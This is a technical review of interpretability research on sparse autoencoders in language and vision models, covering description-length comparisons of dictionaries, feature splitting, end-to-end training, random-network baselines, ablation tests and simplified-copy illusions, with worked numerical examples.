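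### GPT-2 and the cost of the dictionary

For language models, Ayonrinde and colleagues did a calculation but ran no experiment. They used published figures for an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers per token, and allowed 7 bits per value. The SAE had 25,000 latents, of which 65 were active on average. They compared it with two extremes. One is to send the raw activations, and the other is one-hot coding, where the dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so only one latent is active at a time.

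| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) | 2,006 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so specifying one 128-token sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The paper reports 13,993 bits for the one-hot code, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but its own formula adds the 7, giving about 2,006 bits. With the correct figure, the SAE still has the shortest message, but the one-hot message is much closer to it in length and much shorter than the message for the raw activations.

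The SAE is also lossy. It accounts for 93% of the variance of the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing except by rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. But the bound overstates the SAE's length, because the order in which the sender lists the active latents doesn't matter. A code that ignores the order needs only about 1,100 bits.

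The one-hot code does badly here mainly because it reserves names for an enormous number of sequences that the sender will never use. Suppose the dataset has a billion tokens and the dictionary has one entry for each. Naming an entry takes 30 bits and its value takes 7, so the sender needs about 37 bits per token. Measured by the bound, this lookup table is 38 times better than the SAE, and it makes no errors on the dataset. But if the sender also has to transmit the dictionary, with its 768 numbers per entry, the total rises to over 5,400 bits per token, slightly worse than sending the raw activations.

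The SAE's dictionary takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 bits, or about 134 million. That is large for a short message, but the SAE saves almost 4,000 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds only 0.13 bits per token. Its size can therefore be ignored if it stays fixed as the dataset grows, but not if every new token can add an entry.

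Researchers still disagree about whether to count the dictionary towards the description length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the decoder's parameters as shared infrastructure and doesn't count them. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective that penalises each dictionary entry the model uses, and interprets this as a penalty for adding a new primitive.

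Even with a fixed-size decoder, the shortest code may not be an explanation. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a learned compressor that encodes activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 bits for the original activations at 16 bits per number. The model predicts text equally well with the compressed activations. This code is about a ninth as long as the SAE's, though the two aren't directly comparable, since the layers differ and the compressor only has to preserve predictions. Nobody designed the compressor to have parts that people can read one at a time, so the reason to prefer the SAE is its independent additivity, not its brevity.

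### When two latents become three

Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. This feature splitting can be useful, but Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. These take up space in the dictionary without explaining much more.

They use a simple model to show when description length favours splitting. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, that are either on or off. One SAE has a latent for each. Another has three latents that are never active together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The two SAEs rebuild the activations equally well. If each feature is on for 10% of inputs, the lengths depend on how often they occur together:

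| | Latents | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both on 1% of the time) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| A and B linked (both on 9% of the time) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | 3 | 0.11 | 0.598 |

In the first row, for example, the length is 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, where H is the entropy of an on-off latent. Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, because "both" counts as one active latent instead of two. It lowers description length only when the features are linked, which is an improvement, but the link doesn't have to be strong. The three latents need fewer bits than the two once both features are on for about 2.5% of inputs, even though three quarters of the inputs with A still don't have B.

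The difference in length also comes entirely from encoding each latent separately. Both SAEs distinguish the same four situations, so with either one, a sender who used the correlations between latents would need 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 bits in the linked case. In the linked case this saves 0.343 bits for the SAE with two latents, which is the average information that A and B carry about each other on Myrvold's measure. The description length therefore shows which dictionary suits a sender who has to ignore correlations, not whether the network itself has a separate part for "both".

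The same is true of hierarchies. Suppose 10% of texts are about animals, and half of those are about birds. An SAE might have one latent for birds and one for other animals, which takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer to send whether the text is about animals first, and to send "bird or not" only if it is. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.569 bits, and they point out that such a code is never longer than the first one. It raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.15, so training for sparsity alone would never favour it. But the advantage depends on a code that uses the fact that birds are animals. If the sender encodes "animal" and "bird" separately, the message takes 0.755 bits, which is longer than the message without a general latent for animals.

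### Blue squares and Einstein

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

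To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, the researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the two SAEs' latents overlap, and the researchers have to remove the smaller SAE's version. They found both kinds of latent, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar.

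They then tested whether the latents of a larger SAE were atomic. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary of the SAE with 49,152 latents, to rebuild each dictionary entry from about 4 of 2,304 simpler parts. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the dictionary entries, so the parts it found may not fully describe many of the latents.

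Leask and colleagues attribute such combined latents to the sparsity penalty, and illustrate this with coloured shapes. An SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active on each input. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one is active on each input.

Description length doesn't necessarily correct this. If the nine combinations are equally common and the sender encodes each latent separately, the six latents take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits and the nine take 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits. The dictionary with a latent for "blue square" therefore gives the shorter description, although colour and shape are independent. The result differs from the example with A and B because every object has exactly one colour and one shape. A sender who knew this could name either a colour and a shape or one of the nine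 combinations in log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The two descriptions would then be equally long, and if the decoder were included, the six latents would give the shorter total because there are fewer entries to send.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and advise researchers to try several sizes on the task they care about. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

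### A broad latent that disappears and returns

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each of its vectors from a few "atoms" out of a very large set. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. One condition is that the SAE allows about the right number of latents to be active. The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one.

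They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the dictionary entries in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in all five larger sizes. If larger dictionaries only split broad latents into narrower ones, that proportion should have been much lower.

Peng and colleagues also found broad latents that disappeared and then came back as the SAEs grew. In the smallest SAE for one model, a single latent responded to at least 88% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent responded to every "ah" input but to less than 40% of the inputs for each of the other three beginnings, which had their own latents. In the SAE with 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside narrower latents for the two-letter beginnings, and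 it responded to at least 93% of the inputs in each group.

They explain this with an example about pets. If an SAE has room for one latent, it learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat", but then two latents have to be active at once to represent a pet dog. A tight limit on active latents can therefore favor combined latents such as "pet dog" even in a large dictionary.

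The number of active latents in these SAEs rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly. They also cite work by David Chanin and colleagues, who found that setting this limit wrongly makes the learned directions correlated. If so, a higher L0 could prevent some of the splitting that Ayonrinde and colleagues wanted to prevent by counting bits.

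Peng and colleagues also prove that if the atoms occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors perfectly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. They call the number of entries used at once the description length, but they don't count bits. The coloured shapes don't meet the condition, since nothing in that example is both red and blue. It is hard to know whether the features of a real language model meet it. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the inner layers of a model that generates text.

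### A vision model, and the missing test on language models

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment that uses description length to compare dictionaries, training 288 of them on the activations of the vision model DINOv3. They suspected that many features have several dimensions, such as the direction and height of the light in a scene, and that ordinary SAEs split these features into many separate latents. Their alternative groups latents into blocks, and the latents in each block activate together.

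The description length has four parts: which blocks are active, the values inside those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary's own length divided by the number of tokens. The allowed error was chosen by degrading DINOv3's activations and measuring how well the model could still support other tasks. Classification hardly suffered until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10%.

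Blocks save bits mainly because the sender has fewer items to identify. Identifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. If each block has three latents, identifying the same 48 active latents individually out of 24,576 takes 497 bits. Larger blocks also need more values, so there is a trade-off. In one of the three designs, the description was shortest with two to four latents per block. In a second, it was shortest with between one and three, where one latent per block is an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and rely on the general trend rather than any exact block size.

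They also tested the blocks on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This shows the method works when its assumptions are true, but the researchers had built those assumptions into the data.

No published study appears to have chosen a language model's SAE by training many at the same error and comparing their description lengths. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) counts bits with much the same formula, but to measure how much information the agents exchange rather than to choose an explanation.

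The figures that Leask and colleagues published for their GPT-2 SAEs allow a rough calculation. Their SAEs have different errors, so we have to add the bits needed to bring each one down to the error of the largest. If the errors are normally distributed and all 768 dimensions need correcting, this takes about 384 × log₂ of the ratio between the two errors. With 7 bits per value, five of the eight SAEs compare as follows:

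| Latents | L0 | Error | Bits for latents | Bits for correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 482 | 1,066 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 280 | 1,068 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 137 | 1,041 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 33 | 991 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 0 | 1,035 |

The dictionaries add at most about 2 bits per token when spread over the 300 million tokens of training data. The SAE with 49,152 latents has the shortest total description length, and none of the three sizes left out of the table does better. Leask and colleagues decomposed this SAE's latent for Einstein, so the shortest description of the activations isn't made of atomic parts.

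The ranking also depends on how many dimensions need correcting. If only half did, the SAE with 768 latents would have the shortest total, at 825 bits. A proper test would require deciding how much accuracy matters before comparing lengths, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv3.

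## Latents that reconstruct activations but barely affect the output

The dictionary comparisons so far have mostly measured error as the squared distance between a layer's activations and their reconstruction. This treats errors in all directions as equally bad, although later layers may amplify some directions and ignore others. An SAE can therefore describe a layer briefly and accurately but leave out most of what the network uses.

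### Variance and effect

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, a₁, is 10 if the text is in French and 0 if not. The second, a₂, is 1 if the current sentence is a question and 0 if not. Half of the sentences are French, half are questions, and the two properties are independent. The output is the network's score for a question mark:

y = 0·a₁ + 10·a₂

We want to summarise the activations with one latent, plus a constant for whatever the latent doesn't track. The variance of a₁ is 25 and that of a₂ is 0.25.

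| What the latent tracks | Average squared error | Variance of activations explained | Variance of output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.25 | 99% | 0% |
| Questions | 25 | 1% | 100% |

No single latent has a lower squared error than the one for French. But if we replace the activations with this summary, a₂ is always 0.5 and the output is always 5. A second latent would fix this here, but a real network has far more directions than an SAE can use at once, so including a small direction can mean leaving out a large one.

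The scale of activations along a direction can also be arbitrary. Multiplying a₂ by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 would not change the network's output for any sentence. But the variance of a₂ would become 2,500, and the single latent that best reconstructs the activations would track questions.

This example contains two failures, a latent with no effect and a relevant direction that no latent captures. Changing the data can produce a third. Suppose 90% of the French sentences are questions, but only 10% of the others are. The best single latent now points in the direction (0.997, 0.080). It still tracks French almost perfectly, so anyone who looked at the texts that activate it would label it "French". Yet ablating it on a French text lowers y by about 8, because it also points slightly towards questions.

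| Failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| A latent has no effect | Ablate the latent |
| A latent's effect differs from its label | Predict an effect from the label, then ablate the latent and compare |
| No latent captures a relevant direction | Replace the activations with the whole reconstruction and see how much worse the network does |

### Training on the output

An early demonstration of the problem in language models came from Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They suspected that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. To test this, they trained SAEs with three objectives, each of which included the usual sparsity penalty:

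- *Local* training, the standard method, minimises the squared error of the activations.
- *End-to-end* training puts the reconstruction into the network, runs the remaining layers, and minimises the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same.
- *End-to-end training with downstream reconstruction* also minimises the squared error of the activations in all later layers.

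The network's own weights stay fixed. Most experiments used GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents, and some used a million-parameter model trained on simple stories. The researchers measured how much each SAE worsened the model's next-token predictions, how many latents were active on an average token, and how many were in use, meaning active at least once in 500,000 tokens. The table compares SAEs that worsened GPT-2's predictions by roughly the same amount. Each entry gives the average number of latents active per token, out of the number in use.

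| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 73.5 of 41,000 | 69.4 of 26,000 | 162.7 of 33,000 |
| End-to-end | 33.4 of 22,000 | 27.5 of 22,000 | 62.3 of 25,000 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.2 of 18,000 | 36.8 of 15,000 | 70.2 of 25,000 |

The local SAEs needed about 2 to 2.5 times as many active latents. The match in performance isn't exact, and at layer 10 the local SAE did slightly better than the others, so some of its extra latents improved the predictions. But neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably helped local training at layer 6. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. In automated tests, latents from the third method were at least as easy to interpret as local ones.

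Braun and colleagues also found a real case of high variance with little effect on the output. One cluster of similar latents at layer 10 contained 593 from the local SAE and only 2 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The local latents all pointed partly away from the direction in which the activations vary most. Activations along this direction are enormous at the first token and much smaller afterwards. When they replaced the value along this direction at every later token with a value from another text, the KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01. Doing the same to any of the 29 directions with the next most variance changed the predictions more.

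The replacements were ordinary values for later tokens, so an extreme value there might still affect the output. The cluster also contains less than 2% of the local SAE's latents and explains only a small part of the difference between the dictionaries.

### The right output by a different route

Training an SAE on outputs has its own risk, because the SAE can hide how the network computes them. Suppose an SAE for the three-unit network that computes the absolute value of x has a single latent, which points along the first unit and has the value h₁ + h₂. It replaces (3, 0, 3) with (3, 0, 0), and (0, 2, 0) with (2, 0, 0). The output is right for every input, and the SAE uses one latent instead of two and leaves out the third unit, which doesn't affect the output. But negative inputs now reach the output through the unit for positive inputs, so the SAE no longer shows that the network handles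 the two signs separately.

Braun and colleagues anticipated this problem and found signs of it. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE led to predictions about as good as the local SAE's, but it reproduced the activations of every later layer much less accurately. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, which suggests there are many ways to get the same outputs.

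Part of the mismatch is a difference in scale. The end-to-end SAE shrank activations at layer 6 to about 31% of their original length on average (ignoring the first token), which GPT-2 can tolerate because it rescales activations before using them. Correcting for scale greatly reduced the error but didn't change the overall pattern.

Braun and colleagues' remedy is downstream reconstruction, which also trains the SAE to reduce squared error in later layers. With it, the errors in those layers were close to those of the local SAE, and different starting points led to similar latents. This is good evidence that the activations follow a path closer to the original. The remedy is incomplete because squared error in later layers again favors directions with high variance, whether or not the output depends on them. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may encourage less important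 latents. The remedy would do nothing in the three-unit network, which has no layer between the units and the output.

Description length would favour the wrong SAE here. If we apply the earlier upper bound to the layer 6 SAEs, count only the latents in use, and allow 7 bits per value, the messages take 1,504 bits per token for local training, 589 for end-to-end training, and 768 when downstream reconstruction is added. If we only require good predictions, the end-to-end SAE gives the shortest description, but it departs most from the network's own computational path. Adding downstream reconstruction takes 179 more bits per token and makes the SAE more faithful to the network's mechanism.

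### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE might also describe structure in the text that would be there regardless of what the network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. One of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before.

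They judged the latents mainly by "fuzzing" scores. A language model reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were near 0.5. The score measures only how well someone can predict a latent's activation from the text, so a latent for the word "Paris" can score highly in a network that does nothing useful with the word.

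Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations, and their experiments on toy models give some support to both. One is that random layers preserve structure already in the embeddings. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero. A random layer with weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active entries but different directions. An SAE could find these directions just as well as the originals. The other is that random non-linear layers make activations sparser than their inputs.

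Latents from trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. The researchers measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, but latents in the random models mostly continued to respond to one token or a few.

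Some other results favour SAEs. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues agree that random versions of small models score lower, but found that the gap narrows in larger models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extract far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that rare concepts in language often go with rare words, whereas an important chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This may explain why the chess experiment detected learning that fuzzing scores missed.

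Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and they did not test whether the latents affect the output. They note that measuring how well reconstructed activations preserve a random model's predictions makes little sense, since those predictions are already terrible. A latent in a random network could still have a large effect on its meaningless output, so a latent's effect on the output doesn't show that training produced the latent.

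### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained networks and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They compared three such baselines with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first had fixed random dictionary directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

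One of their tests, a causal one, used RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether researchers can change one fact about a thing without changing others. For example, they might transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model puts Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the rest. Ordinary SAEs of one common type scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

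Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the high-scoring baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with where it started. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Random directions that were completely fixed scored only 0.57 to 0.62. Training the directions helps with causal editing, though perhaps less than one would expect.

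The benchmark also trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer. With tens of thousands to choose from, a good selection may compensate for poor latents, much as a flexible alignment map can compensate for a random network.

### Labels and effects

Researchers usually find the latents for a task by looking for those whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence does not in general determine what an intervention will do. The idle unit in the three-unit network is a simple example, because its activation always equals the first unit's.

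Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as ablating the latent ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

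Their alternative is to use gradients. The gradient gives the change in the output per small change in each activation, so we can estimate an ablation's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change the ablation makes to the activations. In the example about French questions, the gradient is (0, 10), so removing 10 from a₁ should have no effect on y, and removing 1 from a₂ should lower y by 10.

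On versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, gradients correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35% of these cases, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the probes were applied only to the last token, so they predicted no change if a latent was active elsewhere. Gradients are exact only for very small changes, so ablations remain the better test.

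Ablations have had mixed results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which examines a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, reports that ablating the top-ranked latents did no more damage than ablating random sets. The latents did matter, but the ranking didn't identify the important ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a more favourable result for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating the latents selected for a task lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of SAE. These drops were larger than one would expect from ablating the same number of similarly active latents, so at least some latents affect the output.

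One can also look at a latent's connections instead of the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each latent's directions with the network's weights in three places:

- The embedding weights indicate which input tokens tend to activate the latent.
- The unembedding weights, which turn the final activations into token scores, indicate which output tokens the latent promotes.
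- The attention weights of the next layer indicate whether the latent affects where the heads attend.

One latent in Gemma 2 9B most strongly promotes output tokens such as "your", "yours" and their equivalents in other languages. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens like this, though the exact proportion depends on the researchers' cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents mostly matched input tokens in early layers and output tokens in late layers. A label based on the input could therefore describe well when an early latent activates but give little idea of how it affects the output.

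Liu and Deng checked these predictions by ablating latents on texts that strongly activated them. Removing a latent with a coherent group of output tokens typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a comparison latent of similar size, active at the same position, typically changed that score by only 0.02 to 0.13. The test measured only that token's score, so the comparison latents may have had effects elsewhere. Some latents act through attention. When the weights indicated that a latent makes a head focus on a few targets, removing it typically changed that head's attention at least 40 times as much as removing a comparison latent. For latents that instead attract a head's attention from later positions, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37.

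A network's weights can show that a part is idle even when its activity doesn't, as with the third unit, whose outgoing weight is zero. But comparing a latent with the output tokens ignores the layers in between, which may cancel or reverse the latent's effect. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the network's parameters instead of using latents.

### Directions that no latent captures

Ablating latents one at a time can't show what a dictionary has missed. Researchers often leave the reconstruction error in place during an ablation, as in the studies of the Turkish example and of in-context tasks. This isolates the latent's effect, but it also leaves intact the effect of any direction the SAE has missed. Braun and colleagues cite a finding by Samuel Marks and colleagues that, for some behaviours, a significant part of the causal effect passes through this error instead of the latents.

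Korznikov and colleagues measured how many feature directions SAEs miss, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each vector by adding about 20 of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

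Squared error is averaged over inputs, so ignoring a rare feature barely increases it, just as ignoring a small one does. This is true of a feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, even if the network depends on it completely when it occurs. This experiment didn't include a network, so it couldn't test whether the missing features would have mattered.

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) tries to protect small directions without measuring the network's output. Besides the usual squared error, training penalises an SAE if linear probes (the "decoders" of the title) fitted to the reconstructed activations make different predictions from probes fitted to the original activations.

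In a simplified version of the problem, leaving out a direction with variance v costs v under squared error, but (v/(v + λ))² under the new measure, where λ is a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. With λ = 0.1, the costs for French and questions change as follows:

| | French | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 25 | 0.25 |
| Difference in probe predictions | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the French direction is now only about twice as bad as leaving out the question direction, instead of 100 times as bad. A summary with room for one direction would still keep the French one. To keep the question direction instead, a researcher would have to declare that tasks about questions matter at least twice as much as tasks about French. That is reasonable if the researcher knows which tasks matter, but it doesn't tell us which directions the network uses.

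On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Deshpande's method reduced the difference in probe predictions by about 11% without increasing squared error. When Deshpande put the reconstructed activations back into the network, the network's predictions on ordinary text were also slightly closer to the originals than with a standard SAE. But on sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, the network's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the standard SAE, a loss that didn't show up in the average over ordinary text.

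## Simplified copies of a network that fail on new inputs

Some of the latents in the last section barely affected the output even on the texts that researchers used to study them. A simplified description of a network can also do well on familiar text and then fail on text of another kind. Dan Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this by replacing parts of small transformers with simpler versions and comparing these copies with the originals. (He is not the Michael Friedman who counted laws.)

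### Brackets, code and three ways to simplify

Some of the transformers learned Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced strings of brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket that is still open. A network can find this bracket by working out how deeply nested each position is and then attending to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

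The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The test strings included new nesting patterns and greater depths. Other transformers learned to complete Java code, and the researchers also tested these on other programming languages.

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier one. Dan Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in three ways:

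- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The copy keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
- K-means clustering sorts the vectors into a fixed number of groups. The copy replaces each vector with the average of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all of a head's attention to the position that received the most.

They then measured how well each copy agreed with the original network, whether or not the original was right. One measure was how often the two made the same top prediction or, for a single attention head, attended most to the same position. Another was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

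The copies generally agreed with the originals better on familiar inputs than on shifted ones. For one attention head, the copy was already rough on familiar inputs, with 75% agreement, and agreement fell to 61% on shifted ones, so disagreements rose by more than half. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the copy did not, but sometimes the copy did better, perhaps because simplifying a head can remove stray attention that causes errors in the original. A copy that does better this way is still a worse guide to what the network will do, because it doesn't reproduce the network's errors.

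The copies showed no gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, or on a test from SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands into sequences of actions. In that test, the model sees the command "jump" only by itself in training and must then translate combinations like "jump twice".

### How a small direction becomes important

A hypothetical network shows how the gap can arise. Suppose it uses two activations, a₁ = min(d, 3) and a₂ = max(0, d − 3), to represent a bracket's depth d, and later adds them to recover d. In the data used to build the simplified copy, 1% of the brackets have depth 4, and the rest are split equally among depths 1, 2 and 3.

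1. In these data a₁ varies a lot, while a₂ is zero 99% of the time.
2. The direction with the most variance therefore lies almost exactly along a₁, and accounts for 98.6% of the total variance.
3. A copy that keeps only this direction reads depths 1, 2 and 3 correctly after rounding, but reads depth 4 as 3. It agrees with the network on 99% of the brackets.
4. In new strings, half of the brackets have depth 4. The copy now agrees with the network on only 50%.

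The copy makes the same mistake in both sets of strings, but makes it far more often in the second.

A misread depth can change the prediction. After "( [ { ⟨ ⟩", the correct closing bracket is "}". The copy assigns "⟨" the same depth as "{", and "⟨" is more recent, so a head that looks for the most recent opening bracket at depth 3 would choose "⟨" and predict "⟩". But after "( [ { ⟨", the same head would still correctly choose "⟨", even with the wrong depth. Some errors in a copy therefore show up only on certain inputs.

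The choice of inputs can also determine which explanation is shorter. Suppose describing a₂ takes 200 bits, and we mark the misread brackets with the enumerative code used earlier for binary strings. Both explanations describe a₁, so we leave its description out of the totals.

| Explanation | 1,000 familiar brackets | 1,000 new brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Without a₂ | 91 bits | 1,010 bits |
| With a₂ | 210 bits | 210 bits |

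For the familiar brackets, the description is shorter if it leaves out a₂ and lists the ten exceptions, but for the new ones, leaving out a₂ makes the description almost five times as long. More familiar brackets would help, since with 10,000 of them the exceptions take 821 bits and including a₂ makes the total description shorter. But if the sample has no brackets deeper than 3, no amount of data will justify describing a₂.

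### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Labels for parts of a network depend on the data too. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Within a single collection of texts, a neuron's top sentences often seemed to share one simple concept. But for some neurons, including neuron 221, the apparent concept changed from one collection to another. Annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in the space of activations looked about as meaningful as the neurons.

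Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three sources for this illusion. Common text datasets cover only a narrow range of possible English. BERT places sentences with related meanings near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A map can illustrate the first two. The northernmost cities in France are near Belgium, and the northernmost cities in Australia are tropical. Someone who saw only one of these lists might conclude that "north" means "near Belgium" or "tropical". Each label would summarise its own list well, but neither is the reason a city is on the list.

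### Circuits in more recent models

These earlier results concern small or old models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The usual methods for finding circuits estimate how much each connection in the model affects the output on each example, average these estimates over a dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai and colleagues scored each circuit by how well it preserved the model's preference for the right answer, from 1 if it matched the full model to 0 if it did no better than the model with all of the circuit's components ablated.

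One study made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. It then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

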